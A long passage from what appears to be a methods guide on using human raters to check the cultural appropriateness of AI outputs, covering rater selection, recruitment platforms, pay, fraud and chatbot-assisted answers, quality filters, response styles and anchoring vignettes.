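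A team can also ask the raters about their own values. In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) gave their raters a questionnaire with 36 statements on care, equality, proportionality, authority, loyalty and purity. They sorted the raters into six clusters by the similarity of their answers and compared these clusters with eight world regions. For each group, they divided the agreement among its members by the agreement between its members and outsiders, so a ratio above 1 indicates a group with a perspective of its own.

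The regions' ratios ranged from 1.00 to 1.36, and six of the eight were significantly above 1. The value clusters ranged more widely. The most distinctive had a ratio of 1.46, higher than any region's, but members of the lowest, at 0.75, agreed less with each other than with outsiders. Region is the safer default, and a team can recruit by region, whereas it learns people's values only after they have answered the questionnaire. Neither method produced a group with a single view, since agreement was only 0.18 out of a perfect 1 even in the most cohesive cluster.

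### Countries are not cultures

*Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) combined 558 studies that used Hofstede's dimensions. Only 16–21% of the variance in values lay between countries, and the rest within them. For power distance, seven broad occupational groups accounted for about half of the variance, far more than the 32 countries and regions. A lawyer in Shanghai may therefore share more work-related values with a lawyer in Manhattan than with a construction worker in Shanghai.

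The true share of variance within countries is probably even higher, because Taras and colleagues worked with the averages of whole samples, such as the students in one study, and averaging removes the differences between individuals. In Hofstede's data on individual answers, country accounted for 4.2% of the variance.

So a country's average is a poor guide to any one person in it. Drawing conclusions about individuals from a group's average is known as the ecological fallacy. *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013) calls descriptions of people or organisations derived this way "invalid and misleading".

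Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) defend grouping people by country in *On "Nationology"*, where they argue that culture is collective by definition. Averaging over many people removes their individual variation and leaves the country's central tendency. Minkov and Hofstede (2012), in *Is National Culture a Meaningful Concept?*, found that regions of the same country tend to cluster together. Differences between those regions can still matter. *Is "regional culture" a meaningful concept?* compared 60 Russian regions and found that they differed in individualism, much as nations do.

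The defence works for claims about a group, but not for assumptions about individuals. "Seventy per cent of South Korean office workers find this email rude" can be true even if nationality is a poor predictor of any one worker's opinion, but it would not justify an assistant that adds a remark on the weather for every user with a Korean name. The objection from Taras and colleagues is also limited to values. They accept that country may be the best proxy for language, customs and artefacts, so choosing raters by country is more suitable for checking what people eat at a festival than what offends them.

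Claims about larger regions require more caution. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023) warns that no chosen country fully represents its region, and that researchers tend to choose countries where others have already collected data. A team that recruits in Egypt and Qatar should therefore make claims about those two countries instead of "Arab culture".

### Who counts as a member

After choosing a proxy, a team needs a rule for who qualifies as a rater. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026), which had people check everyday cultural knowledge extracted from language models, used one of the strictest rules.

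| Study | Who could take part | Raters |
|---|---|---|
| *JuICE* | People who had spent half their lives in the country and knew English and the local language | 10 to 14 per country |
| *XL-SafetyBench* | Native speakers with 15 years in the country, a bachelor's degree and relevant expertise | 2 per country |
| *LLMs as Cultural Archives* | Native speakers with 10 years in the country whose parents were both natives living there | 2 per country |
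| Johnson and colleagues | Current or former residents of Kerala or Tamil Nadu, and blind or low-vision people in Britain | Workshop participants |

These rules admit different people. A 24-year-old who moved to Indonesia at the age of ten has spent 14 years there, which satisfies the half-a-life rule but not the 15-year rule. A 58-year-old who left Indonesia at 30 satisfies both, despite 28 years abroad. If the items concern current slang or office manners, the younger person is probably the better judge. A team could also require, for example, that raters have lived in the country within the past five years.

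The rule about parents excludes raters with an immigrant parent, however long the raters themselves have lived in the country. This may be reasonable for a study of customs that families pass down, but for a product that everyone in the country will use, it leaves out people whose judgement matters.

Many teams want raters with little exposure to other cultures. For *VideoNorms* (2025), a benchmark on social norms in videos, all six raters described themselves as monocultural. They had grown up with one language and had never lived abroad. All were between 25 and 29 and had bachelor's degrees. Their judgements are unlikely to reflect life in another country, but we can't tell from them whether older people or people without degrees would disagree.

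Bicultural raters can explain why a reply that sounds normal in one country seems odd in another, and they may be the target group for advice to migrants. However, their own standards may have shifted. A South Korean manager who has spent ten years in Chicago might no longer find "Hi Ms. Han" abrupt.

Requiring fluent English favours people who may have more contact with foreign media and colleagues than their neighbours do. Davani and colleagues required it because their texts were in English. Raters in sub-Saharan Africa and East Asia said they did not understand a text about 2% of the time, compared with 6% in North America. Some may have been reluctant to admit confusion, but the requirement probably also selected people with unusually good English.

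Requiring a degree has a similar effect. All ten raters for *LLMs as Cultural Archives* had one, although they needed only a high school diploma. Graduates may be good at explaining a taboo, but they cannot show how many people without degrees still observe it. Taras and colleagues found that education separated people's views on power distance almost as well as country did. A study using only graduates could therefore underestimate how much two countries differ over the email to Ms. Han.

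### How the number of cells grows

Teams rarely want to balance culture alone. Eight cultures, two genders and three age bands make 8 × 2 × 3 = 48 combinations. Adding two levels of education would double this to 96, and adding five ethnic groups instead would raise it to 240. Even with 48 combinations, one rater from each would mean 48 ratings for every item.

D3CODE has these 48 cells. Its 4,309 raters average about 90 per cell, but each text received only about 30 ratings, so at least 18 cells have no rating for a typical text.

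Davani and colleagues set loose limits for each region instead of trying to fill every cell equally. They aimed for at most 60% men, at most 60% women, at most 60% people aged 18 to 30 and at least 15% people aged 50 or over. Even these limits were hard to meet. In sub-Saharan Africa, only 53 of the 530 raters were 50 or older. Separate limits for age and gender can also be met when some combinations are missing. A group of 100 raters could include 50 women and 15 people aged 50 or over and meet all the limits, even if all 15 were men. The team should therefore check the combinations of age and gender as well as the totals.

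Without such limits, the groups can differ in more than culture. In *CulturalFrames* (2025), 78% of the raters in Chile were men, compared with 32% in China. The average age was 31 in Chile and 44 in Japan.

A reasonable compromise is to balance the few characteristics most likely to distort the comparison and record the others. The team should fix the number of raters in each cultural group and loosely balance age and gender within it, because their effects on ratings can differ between zones, as they did in D3CODE. It should also balance any characteristic central to the claim, such as religion for jokes about religion. It can usually record education, languages, years abroad, urban or rural upbringing and the other geographic proxies without balancing them. Each adds one question to the survey, and the team can later check whether it explains a difference.

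Some categories matter only in certain countries. Davani and colleagues did not analyse caste, for example, because they wanted categories that people would recognise everywhere. Asking about others can put raters at risk. The same researchers set gender quotas only for men and women because collecting information about non-binary identity is unsafe in many countries. In a group of ten, birthplace, age and religion may be enough to identify a person, so a team should collect only what it plans to use.

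### Letting communities define "appropriate"

Even well-chosen raters usually answer questions that the researchers wrote. *JuICE* instead let its raters highlight any passage that seemed culturally or linguistically wrong and explain why in their own words. The researchers then sorted the errors into finer categories. This can reveal problems that a fixed questionnaire would miss, such as a story that uses jasmine as a pleasant city smell when Indonesian readers associate it with funerals.

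Johnson and colleagues involved communities earlier, when deciding what the scores should measure. They worked with residents of Kerala and Tamil Nadu and with blind and low-vision people in Britain. For each community, research team members who belonged to it chose two objects, such as Kerala's snake boat or a guide cane. Workshop participants then described how AI-generated images should and should not show these objects. The researchers turned the answers into rubrics, or lists of scoring criteria, and tested whether a model judge could apply them.

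Johnson and colleagues treat the participants as experts on their own experience, not as representatives of the whole community. A rubric from a workshop therefore shows which faults matter to some members, but not how many others would agree. To find out, a team could ask other members to score the images without seeing the rubric, then compare their scores with those based on the rubric.

The approach also depends on who is already doing research. Johnson and colleagues chose these three communities because members of their team belonged to them, which helped with recruiting participants and interpreting the results. Communities with few members in AI research are less likely to get a rubric, although researchers from outside a community are also less likely to know what its rubric should contain.

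## Recruiting, paying and checking raters across countries

A team that needs managers in South Korea or Hausa speakers in Nigeria has to find them, pay them and check that they are who they claim to be. Many researchers start with a crowdsourcing platform, a website where people do small paid tasks. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey mainly of language-processing researchers, respondents named Prolific (53%) and Amazon Mechanical Turk, or MTurk (47%), most often.

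### Five ways to find raters

The speeds in this table are rough estimates.

| Route | Whom it reaches | Speed | Main cost | Whom it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdsourcing platforms | Registered online workers, mostly in rich countries | Hours to days | Hourly pay and fees | People in countries the platform does not cover |
| Data vendors | A contractor's own workforce | Days to weeks | A negotiated price | People without degrees |
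| Universities | Students and staff, including students from abroad | Days to weeks | Little or no pay | Older people and most non-students |
| Community networks | Members of a particular community | Weeks to months | Training and organisers' time | People outside the organisers' circles |
| Survey panels | People who regularly answer surveys, in many countries | Days | A price per completed survey | People who avoid online surveys |

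Prolific's *Get high-quality, 100% human data in minutes* lists a minimum rate of $8 or £6 an hour. Prolific reports that a data set takes under two hours to complete on average, but that average covers all studies on the platform. A request for 50 managers in Kenya would probably take much longer, if enough of them signed up.

Vendors can reach some countries that Prolific does not. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of models that operate computers, used a vendor whose annotators were 56% Indian and 24% Nigerian, but the vendor generally looked for people with degrees. A vendor's workers may also not come from the cultures being studied. *CultureVLM* (2025) used ten graduates aged 20 to 36, supplied by a contractor, to check questions about more than 100 countries. They could look up facts in a search engine, but that would not have helped them judge what people in those countries find offensive.

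Recruiting through community networks is slow, but it can reach people whom other methods miss. *Toward Cultural Alignment* found its 19 raters through local collaborators and referrals. They had an hour of instruction, spent a week practising on 20 stories, met to discuss their disagreements and then rated 40 stories each. Every community also held three focus groups of about two hours, so the researchers learned why a story seemed wrong as well as how people scored it. A drawback of referrals is that people who know each other may share more views than strangers would. Existing organisations can make this kind of recruiting easier. According to Communications of the ACM's *Aligning AI with Culture*, the Masakhane Research Foundation, which develops language technology for African languages, has over 1,000 participants from 30 African countries.

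*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* compared 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Panels that recruit their own members gave better data than marketplaces that pass on respondents from elsewhere, and cost less per usable answer despite their higher prices. For example, if answers cost $3 each but only 40% are usable, each usable answer costs $7.50, whereas answers at $6 each with 90% usable cost $6.67 per usable answer.

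### Which countries the platforms cover

Prolific lists 40 supported countries and territories, most of them in the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries. It lists another 16, including India, Indonesia, Kenya and Egypt, as having "small participant populations". Neither list includes mainland China, Nigeria, Pakistan or Bangladesh. Participants need only live in a supported country, so Nigerians can join if they live in London but not if they live in Lagos.

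The pool is also concentrated in a few of the supported countries. In April 2026, *What's New* (Osbourne, 2026) put the pool at over 245,000 people active in the previous 90 days. For a survey that July, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports 101,954 active workers in the United States, 53,504 in Britain and 12,785 in Canada. If both counts define "active" the same way, these three countries account for about two-thirds of the pool.

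Other panels can fill some of the gaps. UXtweak's *How big is the User Panel pool?* gives recent counts for a panel that companies use to test websites.

| Country | Prolific | UXtweak, recently active |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 12,785 | 8,764 |
| Brazil | Supported | 34,255 |
| Colombia | Small population | 23,024 |
| Egypt | Small population | 7,843 |
| Bangladesh | Not listed | 5,244 |
| Ethiopia | Not listed | 2,933 |
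| Mainland China | Not listed | 1,000 (listed as "China") |

If the Canadian raters come from Prolific and the Bangladeshi raters from UXtweak, a difference between the panels could look like a difference between the countries. Recruiting some Canadians through each panel would show how much the choice of panel affects the ratings.

Researchers often choose which countries to study based on where recruitment platforms have enough raters. For *Culturally-Aware Conversations*, Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2025) asked people which of five replies best suited a conversation, for instance between a boss and an employee. They recruited raters from the United States, India, China, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Mexico and Nigeria, and write that these countries reflect areas with many Prolific users. Prolific's current list does not support this for China, Nigeria or India, so some of these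 raters may have been emigrants or volunteers from the researchers' own university, where they also recruited. They had only three raters per country, which they attribute to the limited number of participants on Prolific. Choosing countries this way excludes those with few available raters, which may be the countries the models have the least information about.

A study can also have many raters overall but few for the items that need local knowledge. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), a test of hidden bias in language models, used 100 raters from around the world for most of its items but ten raters in India for its items on caste.

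Some teams recruit emigrants instead. Prolific advertises access to "China expat communities". The 104 raters in *Activating the Annotator* (2026) were born in 23 countries, but all lived in Canada or the United States. Ayad and colleagues accepted people "nationally or ethnically affiliated" with a country, which could admit an American with Egyptian parents as an Egyptian rater. Emigrants may know a country well, but their answers are weaker evidence about the people who stayed.

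### Who takes part within a country

Online recruitment in English tends to select young, urban and educated people. The ten South Korean raters for *JuICE* all had to know English. Eight were under 25, none was over 34 and nine were women, so the group probably included nobody in Ms. Han's position. In Bangladesh, 13 of the 14 raters were men and ten were under 25.

If raters in every country are the same kind of person, the countries will probably look more alike than they are. English-speaking students in Seoul and Dhaka, for example, probably have more in common than their grandparents do. Disagreement within each country will also look smaller, because the people most likely to disagree with the students are missing. But if the kind of rater differs from country to country, the differences between countries can look larger than they are. In *JuICE*, the South Korean raters are mostly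 women and the Bangladeshi raters are almost all men, so comparing the two countries would also mean comparing women with men.

Weighting can correct part of this by giving more influence to people from underrepresented groups. Suppose graduates make up 20% of a country's population but 80 of a study's 100 raters. Half of the graduates and 80% of the other raters find the email to Ms. Han rude. The unweighted result is 56%. If each graduate counts as a quarter of a rater and each non-graduate as four, the result is 74%, which matches the population if the raters in each group are typical of that group.

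The weighted result is less precise because it depends heavily on 20 people. A standard formula for the effective sample size divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 100² / 325, or about 31, so the 100 raters give about as much precision as 31 equally weighted raters would.

The 20 non-graduates may also differ from non-graduates who never go online or don't speak English. If 65% of the non-graduates in the study find the email rude, but 80% of all non-graduates would, the weighted result is 62% instead of 74%. Weighting also can't represent people over 34 if none took part, as in the South Korean group.

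Quotas for age, gender or education set the mix of raters in advance, but they can also bring in raters who answer less carefully. *Representativeness and response validity across nine opt-in online samples* tested nine American survey samples with 13,053 people. The samples with quotas matched the population more closely, including in their attitudes, but their members paid less attention, largely because more of them answered on phones. Two simple attention checks at the start improved the data without making the samples less representative.

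### Local or equal pay

Ayad and colleagues paid raters their crowdsourcing platform's standard rate for each country: $5 an hour in India, $6 in Pakistan and the Philippines, $7 in Egypt, Nigeria and Uganda, $10 in Britain, $13 in the United States, France and Australia, and $15 in Germany and Canada. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* paid each country's minimum wage. For *GENDIS* (2026), a dataset of YouTube comments about gender from India, Kenya and Nigeria, annotators received their institution's consultant rates for each country. *NormViz* reports a single rate of $12 an hour.

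One argument for local rates is that $5 buys more in India than in Germany. Local rates also let a team hire more people. Ayad and colleagues spent $3,022.50 on their final round of annotation, which matches their hourly rates if each of the 31 scenarios took a rater ten minutes. At that pace, paying everyone $15 an hour would have cost $4,650.

Paying raters far above local wages can also attract impostors and make it hard for low-income raters to refuse upsetting work. Greenbook, a market research publication, describes a Venezuelan who reported making up to $2,500 a month from survey fraud, about ten times the country's average urban salary.

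The main argument for equal pay is that raters do the same work, and that a low market rate may reflect a lack of other jobs as much as low living costs. The platform's rates are not a good measure of living costs, since they were 50% higher in Germany than in Britain. Low pay can also affect the ratings. If Indian raters have to hurry to earn a reasonable wage while German raters can take their time, some of the difference between their ratings will come from the pay.

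For a comparison between cultures, it is better to match pay by purchasing power, because this gives people in each country a similar reason to take part and to be careful. A team can start from a local living wage, add the same percentage everywhere and never go below the platform's minimum. It should also publish the rates. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. They found that the papers often left out pay, language skills and the annotators' social background.

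### Offensive material, consent and privacy

Ayad and colleagues had a researcher read every scenario in advance to keep out overtly offensive content. Researchers studying what people find offensive can't screen out such content, but they can describe the material before people sign up, keep sessions short, and let raters skip items or stop without losing pay.

Letting raters skip items or leave can bias the results, because those who do are often the people the material upsets most. If 30 of 100 raters would call an item harmful and ten of those 30 skip it, the measured share falls from 30% to 22%. The team should record skips by group and report them alongside the ratings. An optional question about why a rater skipped would help separate distress from boredom.

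Consent should cover any later use of the ratings, including to train models, and any monitoring of the raters. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, recorded keystrokes, clicks and mouse movements to detect chatbot use, and told participants so in the consent form. The ethics committee that approved the procedures of Ayad and colleagues belonged to the data provider's own quality management division. A committee without a commercial interest in the work would be a stronger safeguard.

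Privacy is harder to protect in small groups. *GENDIS* had three annotators per country, two women and one man, and described their backgrounds only by country team because details about individuals could have identified them. Publishing each rating with the rater's gender would still let anyone who knew the man on the Kenyan team read all his judgements. This would be dangerous in places where people can lose their jobs over an opinion on religion or sexuality. Teams can still report more fully, as Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend, if they publish backgrounds for whole groups and give individual ratings only to researchers who agree to protect them.

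### False locations and careless answers

Some people lie about where they live to qualify for a study. *A Crisis of Unverifiable Data* examined the IP addresses, which indicate a device's location, of 4,225 participants on Prolific. For data from autumn 2024 to winter 2025, it flagged up to about 40% as suspicious, although five standard quality checks had found nothing wrong. An unusual address does not prove fraud, because some people use a VPN to hide their location for privacy, but even a much lower rate of fraud would matter to a study of culture.

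Suppose 70% of South Koreans and 40% of Americans find an email rude. If 40% of the raters recruited as South Korean are really American, the measured South Korean figure drops to 58%, and the measured gap between the countries shrinks from 30 points to 18.

Open sign-up forms are even riskier. In *Managing Sophisticated Fraud in Online Research*, researchers judged 89% of 3,561 responses to an online form in 2022 and 2023 to be fraudulent. The share of responses from eligible people rose from 3.5% to 64.5% after they switched from recruiting only online to local outreach offline.

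Questions about everyday life can identify some participants who give a false location. CloudResearch, another recruitment company, asked participants to name an aubergine in a picture. People in the United States call it an "eggplant", while many people in India say "brinjal". Almost all participants who connected through server farms, which can hide a location, failed such questions, and nearly everyone else passed. However, an immigrant might also fail, and participants can now get the answer from a chatbot.

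Several weak signs that a participant is an impostor are more convincing together than any one alone. In *Engagement and Influence of Food-Related Videos on Social Media*, a study of young adults in Jamaica and Britain, researchers suspected seven people in their first two British focus groups of being impostors. The seven gave vague answers, did not know British supermarkets and asked repeatedly about payment, and some of their emails had timestamps from other time zones. The researchers did not consider an interest in payment or a switched-off camera sufficient evidence on its own.

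Careless answers are also common. Of the 123 raters in the smaller, all-American DICES set, 19 (15%) failed quality checks, as did 40 of the 207 MTurk workers (19%) in another survey. *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) recommends recruiting widely for a short first study and inviting only the participants who did well to the main one. For a study of culture, "doing well" must mean reading carefully, regardless of the opinions given.

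### Raters who ask a chatbot

Chatbot answers submitted by raters are especially damaging in a validation study because they make the human ratings resemble the model's. If a model judge agrees with real raters on 60% of items, and a tenth of the "human" ratings come from the same model, measured agreement rises to about 64%.

Sehgal and colleagues have the most direct evidence of how often online study participants use ChatGPT to complete their work. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with the users' Prolific records from December 2022 to February 2026. Although 68% had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, they used it for only 1% of their 712,930 submissions. Twenty-one people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. A few such people make little difference in a large study, but in a group of five raters, one of them supplies a fifth of the ratings.

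About half of the AI-assisted submissions involved multiple-choice answers, ratings or other fixed responses, so a study that asks only for scores is also at risk. The risk of losing payment did not deter participants either. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 in which the instructions had clearly banned AI. The participants lived in the United States, Britain and Canada. People rating texts in a second language may have more reason to ask a chatbot for help.

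In a survey that included written answers, run in the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin found signs of chatbot use in under 10% of American participants on Prolific and over 80% on MTurk. None of the 50 Prolific participants they asked not to use AI appeared to use it. Blocking copy and paste on MTurk lowered the quality of the answers. Teams should include a polite request not to use AI, since it is easy to add.

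Estimates conflict on how many participants are AI agents, programs that complete a whole study by themselves. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* detected them in 11–16% of responses on MTurk and at most 1% on every other platform. However, Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) notes that Prolific paid for the study and has not let outside researchers test its detector. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that 6% to 41% of participants on seven platforms failed its tests, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some who failed may have been careless humans, since people answering at home for money are probably less attentive than people in a room with a researcher. The higher figures are therefore best read as upper limits.

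### Filters that delete minority views

A common way to remove bad raters is to drop those who agree least with everyone else. In a study of culture, this can remove the group the team set out to recruit.

In a hypothetical study, 41 people rate ten emails as acceptable or unacceptable. Thirty-two raters from one culture call eight of the emails acceptable. Eight raters from another culture accept only four of those eight emails and neither of the other two. The last rater clicks "acceptable" every time without reading.

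| Rater | Average agreement with the other 40 |
|---|---|
| Member of the larger group | 91.5% |
| Person who always clicks "acceptable" | 72% |
| Member of the smaller group | 66.5% |

A rule that excludes everyone below 70% would remove all eight members of the smaller group and keep the careless rater. Cohen's kappa would identify this rater, because someone who always gives the same answer has a kappa of 0 with everyone. But the smaller group would have the next-lowest scores, with an average of 0.40 compared with 0.83 for the larger group.

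Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three such filters, average kappa and two more elaborate methods, on the DICES raters and MTurk workers whose careless members were already known. On the MTurk data, no filter classified people more accurately than keeping everyone. On DICES, kappa and one of the other methods helped only when they removed fewer than 10% of raters. The filters often removed people who held unusual views and missed careless ones, most of whom answered much like everybody else. The careless raters who did stand out tended to repeat one answer instead of clicking at random. Fleisig and colleagues advise removing fewer than 5% of raters with such filters.

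Comparing raters only with their own cultural group would protect the eight in the example, but it could still remove a religious minority within that group. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes a statistical model that estimates a separate answer for each group while allowing for careless raters. In simulations, the model recovered the minority's answers even when the minority provided only a quarter as much data as the majority. It works less well when very few members of the minority rate an item, which is common in studies of culture.

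It is safer to use checks that people can pass whatever their opinions are:

- Show a few items twice and compare each person's answers. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters disagreed widely about how similar two texts were in meaning (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33), but nobody's second rating of a pair differed from the first by more than one point out of five. Agreement alone would have made these careful raters look unreliable.
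- Include items with only one possible answer. The same study asked raters to compare identical texts.
- Look for technical signs, such as several accounts at one IP address or long answers that someone pasted in.
- Ask factual questions about the country, and make them easy enough for people of any class or region.

Honest people fail some of these checks too. If someone has a 90% chance of answering each of five test questions correctly, a rule that requires at least four correct answers will exclude them 8% of the time. The risk is higher for people reading in a second language, so the same check can remove more raters from one country than from another. A team should set the rules in advance, exclude only raters who show at least two different warning signs, and report how many people it removed from each group. If it excludes 3% of American raters and 20% of Indonesian ones, it should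 check the translation and the test questions before concluding that the raters were at fault.

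## Designing a rating task that works across cultures and languages

Even careful raters who share an opinion can give different ratings. In D3CODE, raters in the African-Islamic zone gave scores 0.30 points higher than raters in English-speaking countries. They may have found the texts more offensive, or they may have used the upper part of the scale more freely, and either would appear as strictness in the regression.

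### Habits in using a scale

Survey researchers call such habits response styles. Extreme responding is a preference for the ends of a scale, midpoint responding is a preference for the middle, and acquiescence is a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content.

Suppose ten raters in each of two countries find an email slightly rude and rate it on a scale from 1 (very rude) to 5 (very polite). In the first country, all ten choose 2. In the second, five choose 2 and five choose the neutral 3, so the average is 2.5. If a team rejects every email that averages below 2.5, this one fails in the first country and passes in the second.

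*Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales* (1995) compared how 5,162 high school students in Japan, Taiwan, Canada and the United States answered 57 questions on seven-point scales. The Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the midpoint more often than the North Americans, and the Americans chose the ends of the scale more often than the other three groups. But the differences were small and generally did not change how the countries' average answers compared. Response styles could therefore more plausibly explain a 0.30-point gap between countries' averages than a two-point gap.

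Longer scales may reduce differences between countries in how people use the scale. *Rating versus ranking* (Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues, 2009) compared students' answers on five-point and seven-point scales in 16 countries. The share of middle answers was 21% on five points and 13% on seven. Much of this drop is arithmetic, because random answers would fall in the middle 20% of the time on five points and 14% on seven. But countries also differed less in how often people chose the middle or the extremes. The F-value, which compares the variation between countries with the variation within them, fell from 6.8 to 2.1 for middle answers and from 11.0 to 6.3 for extreme answers. The five-point group were undergraduates and the seven-point group were older business students who answered some additional questions, so the scale may not explain the whole change.

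The longer scale did not reduce acquiescence. On both scales, positive answers outnumbered negative ones by about 57 percentage points. Many of these answers were probably sincere, since respondents were rating the importance of things like high earnings and friendly colleagues. Asking about opposites helps separate acquiescence from real agreement. If 80% of a group agree that an email is polite and 40% agree that it is rude, at least 20% agreed with both statements.

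### Politeness towards the researcher

Raters may also say what they think the researcher wants to hear. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *"Yours is Better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI*, measured this with 450 men in Bangalore, India, who were rickshaw drivers or students at an elite scientific institute. In the first experiment, an interviewer played the same video clip on two identical phones and said one used her new video player. Of 200 men, 103 preferred the phone with "her" player, 41 preferred the other and 56 saw no difference. When a foreign interviewer spoke to drivers through a translator, 35 drivers preferred the phone with "her" player and 7 preferred the other.

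The researchers then made one of the clips visibly worse. Four of 50 drivers preferred the worse clip when the interviewer did not connect herself with either one. That number rose to 27 of 50 when the foreign interviewer said the worse clip used her player, and to 18 of 50 when a local interviewer said the same. Among students, the number rose from 1 to 10 of 50. The foreign interviewer brought a translator, so the drivers faced two people instead of one, which may have added to the effect.

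If a team introduces a model as its own, raters could score it higher than it deserves, especially where they see the researchers as having higher status. Raters should not know who made the model or which reply the team hopes will win. An online form also removes any influence from an interviewer, though not every rater can use one.

### One's own society as the yardstick

People often judge things by comparing them with what is normal around them. Heine, Lehman and colleagues use height as an example in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* A man of 5'9" may call himself tall where the average is 5'8", while a man of 5'11" may call himself short where the average is 6'0".

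To test the reference-group effect, researchers questioned 27 Canadians who had taught English in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada. The questionnaire measured independence and interdependence, roughly how much people see themselves as separate individuals or as members of a group.

| Comparison in the question | Independence | Interdependence |
|---|---|---|
| None | Canadians higher | No significant difference |
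| People in the other country | Canadians higher | Japanese higher |
| People in their own country | No significant difference | Canadians higher |

The second row matches what experts on Japan expected, but the last row partly reverses that pattern. These participants had chosen to live abroad and may have differed from their compatriots. Even so, the same people gave different answers when the question named a different comparison group.

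In *What's Wrong with the Reference Group Effect in Cross-Cultural Research?*, Kusano and Jami (2025) dispute how much it matters that people rate themselves against those around them. In three large international datasets, people in richer countries rated their own social status higher than people in poorer countries did. This difference should not appear if people compared themselves only with their neighbours. Local comparison therefore doesn't erase large differences, but it could still shrink them. People also probably know more about how rich their country is than about how office workers elsewhere write to their superiors.

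Switching to yes-or-no questions would not solve the problem. *How are personality judgments made* found the same effect whether people used a seven-point scale, divided up points or chose between two answers.

For many validations, raters should judge by local standards. If the claim is that South Korean managers find an assistant's emails polite enough, the managers should compare them with the emails they normally receive. The question can state this comparison directly, for example, "Compared with emails you usually receive from junior colleagues, how polite is this one?" A 4 in Seoul and a 4 in Chicago may then represent different amounts of politeness, so they should not be treated as equivalent.

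### Measurement invariance

If raters answer several questions about each item, researchers can test for measurement invariance, which means that the questions measure the same thing in the same way in every group. Suppose raters score emails on three statements: "This is respectful", "This is suitable for a superior" and "This is considerate". The usual model for each answer is:

rating = intercept + loading × judgement + error

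The judgement is how polite the rater finds the email overall, which researchers infer from all three answers. The loading is how much the rating rises when the judgement rises by one point, and the intercept is the expected rating when the judgement is zero. Researchers add one requirement at a time and check whether the model still fits the data:

1. **Same structure.** The same statements belong together in each group. The team can then say that the groups organise their answers in a similar way, but it cannot yet compare their numbers.
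2. **Same loadings.** An equal change in judgement produces an equal change in rating. The team can now compare differences within groups, such as whether adding a greeting improves emails more in South Korea than in the United States.
3. **Same intercepts.** People with the same judgement give the same rating on average. Only now can the team compare the groups' average judgements.

For example, suppose two groups both have a judgement of 5 and a loading of 0.5. If the intercept for "This is considerate" is 1.0 in the first group and 1.5 in the second, the expected ratings are 3.5 and 4.0. The half-point gap comes from the statement, perhaps because its translation is easier to agree with in the second group's language.

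The test can miss a response style that raises the answers to all three statements equally, because the model treats the increase as a more favourable judgement. It is therefore better at finding one bad question than at finding a general habit of giving high scores. A study that asks only one question about each item cannot use the test.

### Anchoring vignettes

One way to detect general habits in how people use a rating scale is to have everyone rate the same reference examples. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) call these anchoring vignettes in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. They asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The respondents then rated five invented people on the same scale, from a woman whose candidate was about to win an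 election to a man who could not vote and "suffers in silence".

The Chinese respondents' raw answers reported more say than the Mexicans' did. But 40% of the Chinese respondents placed themselves below the man in the vignette who suffered in silence. When the researchers compared each person's answer with that person's ratings of the vignettes, the Mexicans ranked higher. This ranking is more plausible, since Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party in a free election.

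The same method could work for emails. In this invented example, six raters use a scale from 1 (very rude) to 7 (very polite). They rate the email under test and three anchors: a blunt one ("Send me the report"), a plain one ("Could you send me the report today?") and a formal one with a greeting, an apology and thanks.

| Rater | Blunt anchor | Tested email | Plain anchor | Formal anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
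| Group A, rater 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Group A, rater 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Group A, rater 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Group B, rater 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Group B, rater 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Group B, rater 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The tested email averages 3 in group A and 4 in group B. To correct for scale use, the researchers replace each score with its position relative to that rater's anchors: 1 if below the blunt anchor, 2 if equal to it, 3 if between blunt and plain, and so on up to 7 if above the formal anchor. All six raters place the email between blunt and plain, so every score becomes 3 and the difference between the groups disappears. If a rater gives two anchors the same score, the position may be uncertain.

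The method assumes response consistency, which means that each person uses the scale the same way for the anchors and for the thing being measured. It also assumes vignette equivalence, which means that everyone perceives the anchors the same way, apart from random error.

Vignette equivalence is a serious problem for studies of culture. Whether a man can vote is a fact, but the groups may disagree about how polite the plain anchor is. If group B finds every email without a greeting ruder than group A does, including the blunt and plain anchors, the correction will remove part of a real cultural difference. Anchors should therefore be cases on which the groups are likely to agree, such as an open insult. If the groups rank the anchors differently, the team shouldn't use them for correction. Agreement on the ranking is encouraging but does not prove that the groups see the anchors alike, so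 reporting both the raw and the corrected results is safest.

### Translating items and questions

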